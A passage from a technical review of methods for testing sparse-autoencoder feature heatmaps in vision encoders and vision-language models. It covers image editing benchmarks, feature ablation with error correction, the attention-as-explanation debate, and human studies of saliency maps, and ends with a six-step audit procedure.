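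With a vision transformer, the tester can drop a patch's token from the sequence instead of filling the patch, since attention works with any number of tokens. But the shorter sequence may also be unlike those the model was trained on, and the feature no longer has a value at the missing token. A reasonable compromise is to run the test by filling patches with the average colour, by blurring them and by dropping their tokens, and to trust a ranking only if it does well in all three.

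The next step is to compare the result with rankings that don't depend on the model. A random order of single patches is too easy to beat, given what Song and colleagues found about compact masks. A fairer random baseline keeps the shape of the map but shifts it by a random distance, wrapping it around the edges of the image. Another baseline should rank patches by distance from the centre. If an attribution map can't beat the centre ranking over a few dozen images, its apparent success may come from people's tendency to centre the subject in photographs. The attribution map should also beat the activation map, because otherwise tracing the evidence has added nothing.

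The studies that documented these faults used convolutional networks and mostly class scores, so what carries over to sparse features in transformers is partly a matter of inference:

| Fault in tests of saliency maps | When the target is a sparse feature |
|---|---|
| Altered images are unfamiliar | Remains, and affects the SAE as well as the encoder |
| A retrained network reads the mask | Disappears without retraining, but the feature may respond to the mask's outline |
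| Compact masks score better | Probably remains, though weaker on a patch grid |
| Scores depend on the fill | Remains |
| Scores are unreliable for single images | Probably remains, so the tester should report the spread across images |
| Maps made by masking have an advantage | Remains if the map and the test use similar fills |

### Editing one attribute at a time

Removing a patch takes away its colour, texture and shape together, so the test can't show which of these the feature responded to. Klotz and colleagues instead compared realistic images that differ in one named respect. They made the images with FLUX.2, a generative model that edits photographs from written instructions.

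Their first set, synCUB, has 2,933 pairs of bird photographs that differ in one attribute, such as a solid or spotted breast, while the bird's pose and the background stay the same. The second, synCOCO, has 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which the second image lacks one type of object, such as an umbrella. People checked every pair in synCOCO. For synCUB, they reviewed the pairs that a classifier had flagged. A later blind check rejected about 10% of the unflagged pairs, so synCUB still contains some faulty edits.

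Before using the pairs, Klotz and colleagues had to decide which features stand for which attribute. They compared the real photographs on which a feature is active with the photographs that people had labelled with the attribute. The standard measure of fit combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An attribute can also be matched to up to three features together, since SAEs often split a concept between several features. Suppose images 1 to 4 show a striped belly. Feature A is active on images 1 and 2, B on 3 and 4, and C on 1, 2, 3 and 5. C is the best single match, with an F1 of 0.75, but A and B together match the label exactly.

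Their procedure finds such groups by adding one feature at a time. It scores features using a version of the measure that favours precision, F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R), which gives A and B 0.83 each and C only 0.75. After choosing A, it sets aside images 1 and 2 and adds B, the feature that best fits the rest. It stops when another feature would not improve the F1 of the whole group.

The edited pairs then test whether the group responds to the attribute itself. A group counts as active if any of its features is active. For each pair, the group's response is 1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if the edit switches it off and 0 if nothing changes. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, is

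TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where Δ_add is the average response of the group for the added attribute and Δ_rem is the average response of the group for the removed one. Take 100 edits from a solid breast to a spotted one. If the "spotted" group switches on in 60 and off in 10, Δ_add is 0.5. If the "solid" group switches off in 40 and on in 10, Δ_rem is −0.3, and the score is 0.8. In synCOCO the edits only remove objects, so Δ_add is zero.

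One of their examples shows why label matching alone isn't enough. The four images that most activated the feature best matching "sports ball" were all related to tennis, and one showed no ball. If the feature stands for tennis, it will often stay active after the ball is edited out, and the TAPAScore will be low even though the label seemed to fit.

### Untrained dictionaries and larger ones

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether the scores distinguish trained SAEs from two controls: random activations and an SAE with random weights. The TAPAScore fell to near zero for both controls on both datasets, and the label-matching score also dropped clearly. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's images are, barely changed. Another score, which measures how well the SAE preserves the encoder's similarities between images, was higher for the SAE with random weights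 than for the trained ones.

The monosemanticity score probably stayed high because the random-weight SAE still received embeddings from a trained encoder. The encoder already places similar images close together, so even a random direction will tend to pick out images that look alike. The score may describe those images correctly, but their similarity comes from the encoder rather than the SAE. This control also can't show whether the encoder learned the concepts, unlike the missing experiment on untrained vision encoders.

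A useful TAPAScore should be near zero for random features, because a feature that matches a label by luck should not respond when an edit adds the attribute. Passing this check doesn't establish that every group with a positive score responds selectively. Klotz and colleagues tested selectivity separately by counting how often groups for untouched attributes changed state, which happened in 12% of cases in synCOCO and 21% in synCUB. They call this drift low, but one change in five is a lot for attributes that were supposed to stay the same. FLUX.2 may have altered other details of the bird, or the features may overlap. Measuring the drift again after asking FLUX.2 to reproduce a photograph without any edit would help to separate these explanations.

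Dictionary size affected the two main scores differently. For TopK SAEs on CLIP embeddings of birds, the match with labels improved as the dictionary grew to 2,048 features, but the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, larger dictionaries also tended to match labels well but respond less to edits. This may be because features in a large dictionary become too specialised. For example, a feature for "striped sparrow" can match the label "striped breast" in ordinary photographs but miss stripes edited onto a warbler.

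Matryoshka SAEs, however, kept improving on synCOCO up to 2,048 features, and the declines were generally milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the largest dictionary they tried had 4,096 features, a twelfth of PatchSAE's 49,152. It is unclear what counts as moderate for an SAE trained on millions of patch tokens.

None of these results tests a heatmap, because the SAEs take the class token from the encoder's last layer. The TAPAScore therefore addresses the concept claim but not the location or evidence claims. For example, a group of features that matched "orange upperparts" was also active on birds with orange undersides, so it had apparently captured the colour but not its place on the body.

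The same pairs could be used to test maps by running them through an SAE for patch tokens. The tester would copy only the edited region back into the original photograph, so that the rest stays identical. Suppose the edit removes an umbrella. If a feature was active only on the umbrella and becomes inactive there, its activation map marked at least part of what it responded to. If the feature was active on the pavement and becomes inactive there, even though the pavement's pixels haven't changed, that activation partly depended on the umbrella. If it stays active on the pavement, it may represent rain.

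## Whether the model's answer depends on the feature

Editing an umbrella out of a photograph removes its colour, its shape and every feature that responded to them. To test whether the model's answer depends on one particular feature, researchers remove that feature inside the model and leave the photograph unchanged.

### Removing one feature from the tokens

Stevens and colleagues use a procedure that takes five steps for a feature k:

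1. Run the image up to the SAE's layer and encode each token h, which gives the activations z and the SAE's copy ĥ.
2. Record the reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ.
3. Set z_k to zero and decode again, which gives a new copy ĥ′.
4. Add the error back, so that the edited token is h′ = ĥ′ + e.
5. Run the rest of the model on the edited tokens and compare the two outputs.

Because decoding is linear, these steps amount to one subtraction:

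h′ = h − z_k d_k

where d_k is the feature's direction, column k of W_dec. Suppose that h is (3, 1), the copy is (2.8, 1.1), and the feature contributes (1.2, 1.6) to the copy. Without the feature the copy is (1.6, −0.5). Adding back the error of (0.2, −0.1) gives (1.8, −0.6), which is exactly h minus the feature's contribution. If the model had continued from (1.6, −0.5) instead, the SAE's own mistakes could have changed the answer.

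A saliency map doesn't allow this test because it has no counterpart to d_k. It gives each pixel or patch a score, and erasing a score changes nothing in the model. Grad-CAM starts from channels that a researcher could switch off, but it adds them together, so the map doesn't correspond to any single channel.

It is better to record how much removing a feature changes the gap between the scores of the model's two leading answers than to count changed answers. If the model barely prefers "blue jay" to the next species, almost any disturbance will change its answer, and if it is very confident, removing an important feature may not. The size of the effect means little without a comparison to the effect of removing other features. These controls should be as active on the image as the tested feature and fire about as often across the dataset. A feature drawn at random from a large dictionary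 is probably inactive on the image, so removing it subtracts nothing. If removing the tested feature narrows the gap by 0.8 and removing each of 50 matched controls narrows it by at most 0.2, the model relied on that feature more than on comparable ones. If removing many of the controls also narrows the gap by 0.8, the answer was easy to disturb.

### Birds, sand and aircraft

Stevens and colleagues tested bird features in layer 11 of a 12-layer CLIP encoder. They added a linear classifier that reads the encoder's final class token and identifies 200 species with 79.9% accuracy. Besides the blue jay reclassified as a Clark's nutcracker, they show three similar cases. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed the classifier's prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Suppressing a feature for a black necklace changed it from Canada warbler to Wilson's warbler, and suppressing "red feathers"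 changed it from purple finch to field sparrow.

In each case the new species lacks the suppressed trait, as expected if the classifier used the feature. But any disturbance that changes the model's answer for a blue jay would probably change it to a similar bird. Stevens and colleagues don't report what happens when they suppress other active features, or how often the test fails. The examples show that a single feature can determine the answer, but not how common this is.

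They also suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 at every patch of a beach scene. A linear classifier that labels each patch then relabeled the sand as "earth, ground" and "water" and left the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. They take this as evidence that the features are independent of one another. But part of the result is automatic, because a sparse feature is already zero at most patches and setting it to zero there does nothing. Those patches could change only through the attention in the last layer.

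Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found much smaller effects in a test with more controls. Sharma trained a convolutional network to recognise 70 families of aircraft and an SAE on the network's last 7 × 7 grid of vectors, then chose eight readable features, such as landing gear and fuselage windows, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most. Sharma measured every change against the SAE's unedited reconstruction rather than adding the error back, but the two methods serve a similar purpose.

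| Intervention | Average fall in the correct class's score | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 block around the feature's peak | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 block | 1.074 | 4.5% |

The ablation shows that the network depended on the blurred regions, where many other features were also active. From the blurring results alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that it depended on these features. The random-feature control is weak because most of the random features were probably inactive. Sharma also tested only eight features in one network, so the small ablation effects may not be typical, but they are a good reason not to treat blurring a patch as a test of a feature.

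### Three cases in LLaVA-NeXT

A chat-style VLM makes the test harder, since hundreds of features are active and the answer is a string of words. *VisualScratchpad*, the tool by Lim and colleagues, narrows the search by using the language model's attention. Its SAE has 32,768 features and takes patch tokens from layer 18 of CLIP's large encoder, whose layers run from 0 to 23. For each word of text, the tool averages the attention that the word pays to each image patch over all the language model's layers and heads. It then ranks the features by

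s_k = Σ a_i z_ik, summed over the patches i

where a_i is the average attention to patch i and z_ik is the feature's activation there. Suppose that one feature has an activation of 4 on a single patch with an attention of 0.1, and another has an activation of 1 on 20 patches with an attention of 0.01 each. Their scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first ranks higher, although the second has five times as much activation in total.

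The tool keeps the top 20 features for each word and groups those that follow a similar pattern across the words. The user can set a group to zero. In an underwater photograph, Lim and colleagues found four groups that matched the four topics of the model's caption. Setting any one group to zero removed only that group's topic. This is the paper's best evidence of selectivity, though it comes from one image.

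The paper's main results are three cases from LLaVA-NeXT. The first two use MMVP, a set of image pairs with similar CLIP embeddings but different DINO embeddings.

In the first case, the model wrongly answered that a cup was on a surface, although glove features were active. Lim and colleagues corrected the answer by adding "with a mitten" to the question. They didn't ablate anything, so this case doesn't test whether the answer depended on the glove features. The new wording may also have made "hand" a more likely answer regardless of the picture. Asking the reworded question about a cup that really is on a surface would have tested for this.

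In the second case, the question was whether an elderly person was sitting or standing, and the model answered "sitting". Its attention fell on the person's walker, and features for wheelchairs and sitting were active. Removing these features changed the answer to "standing". This is a real ablation, but it took two rounds because some features related to sitting remained after the first. When there are only two possible answers, removing more and more features will often change the answer eventually. The result would be stronger if removing equally active but unrelated features for two rounds had left the answer at "sitting".

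The third case is the duck-rabbit illusion. The model first described a duck, then described a rabbit after Lim and colleagues removed the duck features and strengthened the rabbit features. Because they made both changes together, the result doesn't show whether the duck features were necessary. Strengthening the rabbit features might have been enough to change the description, just as steering LLaVA towards a concept can make it describe something that isn't in the image.

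Lim and colleagues present these as case studies and acknowledge that the interface doesn't scale to large automated experiments. They describe setting features to zero and decoding the result, but they describe no step that adds the SAE's reconstruction error back. A user who follows that procedure should first check that the model still gives its original answer when it receives the SAE's unedited reconstruction.

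### Attention as a guide to what the model used

The attention weighting raises an older dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers that read a passage in both directions and then weight the words by attention. They argued that if the weights explained the prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.37. They also often found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

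Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but rejected the conclusion drawn from the second, because the alternative weights didn't come from any trained model and a second explanation doesn't make the original one false. They also gave fixed weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original attention weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights trained to differ from the original ones. The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered.

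*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned classifiers with a single attention mechanism. A VLM has many heads in each layer. Still, one of Jain and Wallace's results suggests a problem for patch tokens. When each word's vector didn't include information from its neighbours, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Patch tokens do include information from elsewhere, so attention to a patch is a poor guide to which pixels mattered.

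Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They asked VLMs to name the main object in a photograph while blocking many combinations of attention heads, then used linear regression on the results to estimate how much each head contributed to the answer. They found no significant correlation between a head's contribution and its attention to the image. In LLaVA models, heads in the early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little to the answer. An average over all layers and heads, like the one in *VisualScratchpad*, gives those heads the same weight as all the others.

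Attention and contribution agreed better for individual image tokens, with a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, although many highly attended patches were unnecessary. One reason is that a head multiplies each token's value vector by the token's attention weight, so a token with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 0.1 contributes less (0.05) than one with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2 (0.2).

These problems matter less when researchers use attention only to choose which features to ablate. If removing a feature reliably changes the answer more than removing matched controls does, it doesn't matter how the feature was found. But a search guided by attention can miss important features, so missing a feature is no evidence that the answer doesn't depend on it.

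### Concepts that survive an ablation

Ablating a feature can leave the model's answer unchanged even though the model relies on the feature's concept, because other features may carry that concept too. SAEs spread concepts over features in two ways. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes feature splitting as a case where the dictionary has narrow features, such as one for commas and one for question marks, but no general feature for punctuation. In feature absorption, the general feature exists but stops firing wherever a narrower feature fires instead.

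The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a token showing a blue jay is the sum of a "bird" direction and a "jay" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. If the SAE uses one feature for each, their activations add up to 2. A single feature that points halfway between them reconstructs the token equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the single feature, and the "bird" feature stays at zero on jays. The "bird" feature's activation map is dark over the jay, and removing the feature there subtracts nothing, although the token still contains the "bird" direction.

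*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. It also warns that the mathematical result covers only a very simple case.

In images, a concept can also be split between neighbouring patches. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* shows that shuffling an image's tokens doesn't change the usual training objective, so the objective doesn't reward the SAE for using the same feature across a whole wing. If a "wing" feature covers only half of the wing's patches, removing it leaves the other half intact.

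Even a single, perfectly placed feature may not remove all of its concept. With the penalty λ from the SAE's training objective, an SAE that rebuilds a quantity of 2 along one direction minimises

(2 − z)² + λz

which gives z = 2 − λ/2. For λ = 1, the activation is 1.5, and the remaining 0.5 goes into the reconstruction error. The procedure then adds that error back, so a quarter of the concept survives the ablation. Adding the error back is still right, because it prevents false positives, but it makes a negative result less conclusive.

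The rest of the model can also compensate when a feature is removed. Kim, Kang and colleagues first blocked one attention head at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that, in 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect. They suggest that other heads take over when one is missing. They then blocked many combinations of heads, an approach that would also work for features. Suppose the answer's score is 1 if either of two features is active and 0 if neither is. With both active, removing one at a time changes nothing, but a regression over all four combinations gives each feature a contribution of 0.5.

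Removing many features at once raises the opposite problem, since the result may not resemble anything the model has processed before. For attention heads, Kim, Kang and colleagues replaced the blocked information with its average because zero would have been unnatural. Zero is more natural for a sparse feature. A feature that fires at a strength of 10 on 1% of tokens has an average of 0.1, so replacing it with zero or with its average gives nearly the same edit. But removing only the blueness from a wing's token may still leave an unusual token.

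When a feature is removed, a model may describe something else in its place. Kravets and colleagues subtracted the "cat" direction from the patches that covered a cat on a couch, and the model described a person sitting there in a white shirt and a red scarf. The model no longer described a cat, so the edit affected its answer, but this result doesn't establish that the cat feature had been suppressing a person feature.

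### The same feature in another training run

Li compared the effects of ablating matched features in SAEs trained from different starting points. Between 12% and 70% of the matched pairs agreed, depending on the setting, and a match with the same effect at half the strength still counted as agreeing. An auditor would want a feature that reappears in every run, but only 50, 211 and 368 of the 640 features in each of the three settings agreed with their matches in all four other SAEs.

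Splitting doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the second SAE's features. In the setting with the fewest matches, this raised the number of agreeing pairs only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

The amount of training data may explain more. Li's SAEs were trained on about a million tokens from 4,000 images, whereas Stevens and colleagues used 100 million. SAEs trained on more data might agree more often. Until somebody tests this, Li's percentages are a poor estimate for large published dictionaries.

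A feature that exists in only one SAE can still give a valid ablation. The edit subtracts a specific vector from the encoder's tokens, and if the answer changes, the encoder's output depended on that vector. But the ablation doesn't show whether the vector is a natural unit of the model or an arbitrary part of a larger one. For an important finding, an auditor should repeat the ablation with an SAE from another run and report both effects.

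### Testing the map one region at a time

Removing a feature from every token tests whether the model uses it, but not whether the model uses it where the map is bright. Suppose that a feature is active on a blue jay's wing and on one patch of sky that holds whole-image information. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each patch affects the answer's score by its activation multiplied by the class token's attention to it:

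| | Wing (four patches) | Sky (one patch) |
|---|---|---|
| Total activation | 10 | 5 |
| Attention to each patch | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Fall in score when the feature is removed there | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Removing the feature everywhere lowers the score by 1.3. 92% of that drop comes through the patch of sky, though most people would attribute it to the wing.

A region-by-region ablation would reveal this. The tester divides the patches where the feature is active into regions, such as the object, the rest of the background and any outlier tokens, then sets the feature to zero in one region at a time, adding the error back as before. Since brighter regions should have larger effects, the tester should compare the effect per unit of activation, which is 0.01 for the wing and 0.24 for the sky. The tester should also try keeping the feature in only one region. If the feature in either of two regions is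 enough to produce the answer, removing it from one has no effect, but keeping it in only one preserves the answer.

No published study appears to have run this full test on the sparse features of a VLM's vision encoder. Sharma comes closest, removing each aircraft feature everywhere and then only at its strongest position. Removing it only at that position lowered the correct class's score by 0.007, about a fourteenth of the fall from removing it everywhere, so the strongest patch accounted for little of the feature's effect. But the map as a whole was probably accurate in this network. The network averages the 49 positions right after the SAE's layer, and apart from a normalisation step, the score is a weighted sum of that average, so a feature's effect at each position is nearly proportional to its activation there. This need not hold in a transformer with attention layers after the SAE.

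Kravets and colleagues tried to remove one object from a VLM's description of each of 100 photographs by subtracting the object's direction from the patches inside its box. The result depended strongly on the encoder. The object remained in 4 descriptions with DINOv2 and in 78 with CLIP. An existing steering method, which they also tested on CLIP, failed to remove the object in 5 cases when applied to every patch and in 53 when applied only inside the box.

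This is probably because CLIP also stores information about the object outside the box. However, the wider edit was much less precise. In 84 of the 100 cases, it removed the object but added details that weren't in the image. These edits also subtract a chosen amount of a direction rather than the amount present, so they are closer to steering than to ablation.

Other experiments on whole tokens also found effects outside the object. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images with coloured squares and replaced some of their tokens with ones that carried the opposite left-to-right order. Replacing only the tokens on the squares didn't reliably change the model's answer about colour, but also replacing the surrounding strips of background changed it immediately.

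*Where To Look?* (2026) measured how much each token in CLIP affected the match between an image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". Across 100 samples, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the person or object described was 0.062. This probably exaggerates the mismatch because the paper measured overlap by IoU. A patch that lies fully inside a box has an IoU of 1/9 if the box covers nine patches and 1/100 if it covers a hundred, so IoU partly reflects the size of the object.

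### Features that never reach the answer

A feature can be active in the vision encoder and match its mask but still have no effect on a VLM's answer. The simplest reason is that the language model may not receive the activations where the feature was found. LLaVA-NeXT takes its image tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer and leaves out the class token, so ablating a feature that an SAE finds in the last layer, or only in the class token, can't change the answer.

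The projector can also block a feature. If the projector is a matrix P and the SAE reads the same tokens as P, removing the feature changes the language model's input by z_k P d_k. When P d_k is close to zero, almost none of the feature reaches the language model. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate the length of P d_k and compare it across features.

Features that pass the projector may still be hard for the language model to use. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, trained a projector between a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen 26-layer language model. They then applied the language model's text SAEs to the image tokens. The image tokens didn't begin to resemble text, with features whose descriptions matched the picture, until around layer 18. Kravets and colleagues found the same delay in two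 Gemma models, but in a LLaMA model the image tokens never resembled text. That model could still answer questions about images, so a poor match with text features doesn't prove that the language model can't use the information.

The depth at which the model uses the information also matters. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced the language model's computations on image tokens with averages. Accuracy often fell little when the replacement covered only early or late layers, but fell much more when it extended into the middle ones. A visual feature that becomes usable only after the middle layers may come too late to affect the answer.

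Finally, the question determines which image information the model uses. Kim, Kang and colleagues found that image information went mainly to the last few tokens before the answer and hardly at all to the words of the question. They suggest that the question's meaning reaches those final tokens first and then guides which image information the heads collect. A glove feature might therefore affect the answer to "What is the person wearing?" but not to a question about a cup.

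Switching a feature on in a blank image, as in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, helps separate these explanations. If the language model names the concept, the feature can affect the answer, and an ablation that leaves the answer about a photograph unchanged suggests that the model didn't use the feature for that question. If the language model doesn't name the concept at any reasonable strength, the feature's signal may be blocked before it reaches the answer. For the cup and the glove, an auditor could switch on the glove features in a blank image and ask the model whether the image shows a hand. That would test Lim and colleagues' suspicion that the word "hand" connects poorly with the visual feature for gloves.

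## What an audit can conclude from heatmaps

Auditors use heatmaps to find faults in models, so even a faithful map is of little use if it doesn't help people spot them. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups gave people saliency maps and measured whether the maps helped them catch bad models or wrong answers. No published study appears to have tested heatmaps of sparse features in this way, so the older results are the best available guide.

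### How people did with saliency maps

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs on photographs in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds and classified pictures of only sky or only bamboo with 97% accuracy. Its saliency maps highlighted the backgrounds, which was visible evidence of the fault.

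To find out whether people would act on such evidence, they asked 54 participants to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants looked at photographs of dogs, the model's predicted breeds and saliency maps. They then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings depended on the model and on the type of map:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad (averaged over noisy copies) | Integrated gradients |
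|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on a spurious background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most participants noticed that the maps for the model with the spurious background didn't highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because its predictions were wrong. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a simulation in which a neural network replaces the participant. The classifier's predictions alone were enough to detect label errors, whereas a network given saliency maps was right only 50–65% of the time. But wrong predictions don't help expose a spurious cue, because a model that relies on one usually gives the right answer as long as the cue is present.

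Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cues that the user doesn't suspect. They pasted a hospital's tag, "MGH", onto the hand X-rays of one age group and trained networks to estimate age. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to that age group for more than 85% of them, and as normal if it did so for fewer than 10%.

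An ideal map of a network that relies on the tag would highlight only the tag. Plain gradient maps of such a network had an SSIM of 0.65 with the ideal map, but maps of the normal network also reached 0.56. On dog photographs with a tag, the normal network's maps were closer to the ideal than the tag-reliant network's maps (0.76 against 0.71). SSIM may exaggerate the resemblance, since the ideal map is mostly dark and any other mostly dark map will look like it. Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a network uses the tag.

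Maps of X-rays without the tag gave no useful warning either. For three of the four methods, the two networks' maps differed, with an SSIM of only 0.35–0.39 between them. But the maps could not highlight a tag that wasn't in the image, and an auditor rarely has a normal network for comparison.

In the same paper, 200 participants rated dog classifiers on a similar five-point scale. Without a warning about possible cues, they gave the faulty model a median of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation and 4 with no explanation. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only for TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. The explanation that worked therefore required people to know what to look for. A dictionary of sparse features might remove this requirement, since it supplies candidate concepts without anyone naming them in advance.

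People also struggled to catch individual errors. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay participants a photograph with a classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Most groups also received some form of help:

| Help | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
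| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These figures include images altered to fool the classifier. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people with heatmaps did better than people with only the confidence score (up to 88.8% against 84.8%). But the heatmap made without the classifier also helped, so much of the benefit probably came from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

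In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw Grad-CAM maps of a bird classifier believed 72% of its correct predictions and 67% of its wrong ones. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show that the maps caused this trust. In another task, participants saw maps for four possible species and had to choose the right one. They succeeded 71% of the time when the classifier was right and 26% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no relation to how well the map matched the object.

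*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the most encouraging results. Its 1,150 participants studied a model's answers, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers on new images without maps. One model told huskies from wolves by the background, and Grad-CAM maps improved people's predictions of its answers by about a third. Some maps also helped with a model that classified leaves. No maps helped people predict when an ImageNet model would confuse two species of fox. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps fail when the highlighted parts of two classes look alike, because a map doesn't show what to look for in the part it highlights. They also found that a method's score on the deletion test didn't predict whether its maps would be useful.

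### Studies of people and sparse features

Sparse features could help with this problem, since each one comes with example images that suggest what it stands for. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand such features, using SAEs for six vision transformers. They analysed answers from 377 participants, who saw the images that activated a feature most strongly, with heatmaps, and then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph or described the feature in words.

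People can learn to predict a feature's map, since the median score for clicks ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labels, where 50 is chance. But their confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. They were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, even though these had the lowest scores for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions.

Two design choices limit what an auditor can conclude from this study. The heatmaps came from RISE, so they show a feature's evidence rather than its activation. The study also excluded features active on more than 10% of patches, which probably removed the "Elsewhere" features. More importantly, nobody in the study had to decide whether a model was faulty.

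Participants in the other recent studies also mostly gave ratings. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students judged whether features were interpretable, and in *FaCT* (2025), 38 people rated concepts shown with or without attribution maps. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to an audit because its participants marked spurious concepts for removal, but its models were built from readable concepts and had no SAE.

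Without such studies, claims about shortcuts can rest on researchers' reading of a feature's top images. For example, *BlueGlass* (2025) reports a feature in the object detector Grounding DINO that responded to hands, and suggests that the detector might use hands as a shortcut. The hypothesis is reasonable, but a detector that used hands properly would also have a feature for them.

### False alarms on construction sites

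One recent audit used sparse features alongside several other tests. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, investigated why two open VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, warn that an excavator might strike a worker who is standing well clear of it. Zhou removed the workers from 355 photographs of construction sites, then pasted the same worker near the excavator in one copy and far from it in another. The models reported a hazard in most of the images:

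| Position of the worker | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Near the excavator | 85% | 100% |
| Far from the excavator | 76% | 100% |
| No worker | 11% | 100% |

Adding a distant worker raised Qwen's hazard score by 1.48 on average, and moving the worker into the danger zone raised it by another 0.62. The worker's presence therefore affected the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position.

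Zhou then tested whether the models encode the distance at all. A linear probe on Qwen's activations separated near from far with an AUROC of 0.82. AUROC is the probability that a random example of one kind scores higher than a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Zhou concludes that Qwen's activations encode the distance but that it has too little influence on the output. This conclusion is much less secure for ordinary photographs, because the same probe scored only 0.52 on 140 unedited ones.

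The SAEs covered the projector, one vision layer and three language layers. Zhou searched them for single features that tracked each property:

| Property | Best single sparse feature | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Worker present | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Excavator present | 0.826 | 0.999 |
| Worker near or far | 0.548 | 0.82 |

Zhou takes the last row as evidence that the distance is spread over many features. But the SAEs left 16–20% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so the dictionary may have lost the distance altogether. A probe trained on all the sparse features could distinguish these explanations. If it also reached about 0.82, the information would be spread over the features, and if it scored near 0.5, the SAE would have lost it.

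The sparse features added little to this audit. They confirmed that Qwen registers workers and excavators, but the probes had already shown this more clearly. Zhou did not make heatmaps of the features or ablate them. The diagnosis came mainly from editing the images. Zhou did remove attention heads and neurons from the models, but none of these removals selectively stopped the false alarms.

Heatmaps might even have made this fault harder to see. A "worker" feature should be active on the worker at any distance, so its heatmap could look right in every false alarm.

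### The audit in order

An auditor can combine the tests in six steps, beginning with the ones that stop a misleading map from guiding the rest:

| Step | What a pass permits | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Testing it, because some result would count against it | Any verdict, because every result would fit |
| 2. Check the token type and shift the crop | Treating the feature's location as stable, if its tokens can reach the answer | Naming the feature after the patch at its peak |
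| 3. Run random controls | Treating the map's match with a concept as a product of training | Using a tidy map as evidence of learning |
| 4. Edit the image | Saying that the edited content affects the feature or the answer | The claim that the feature or answer needs that content in these images |
| 5. Ablate the feature and matched random features | Saying that the answer depends on this feature more than on comparable ones | That claim, but not the claim that the answer depends on the concept |
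| 6. Search beyond the top images | Extending the feature's name and effect to the kinds of image searched | The feature's name, or the claim that its effect is general |

If the map fails at step 2 or 3, the auditor should stop using it as evidence but continue with the edits and the ablation, because a feature with a meaningless location can still affect the answer. A large effect at step 5 doesn't justify a feature name that fails at step 6.

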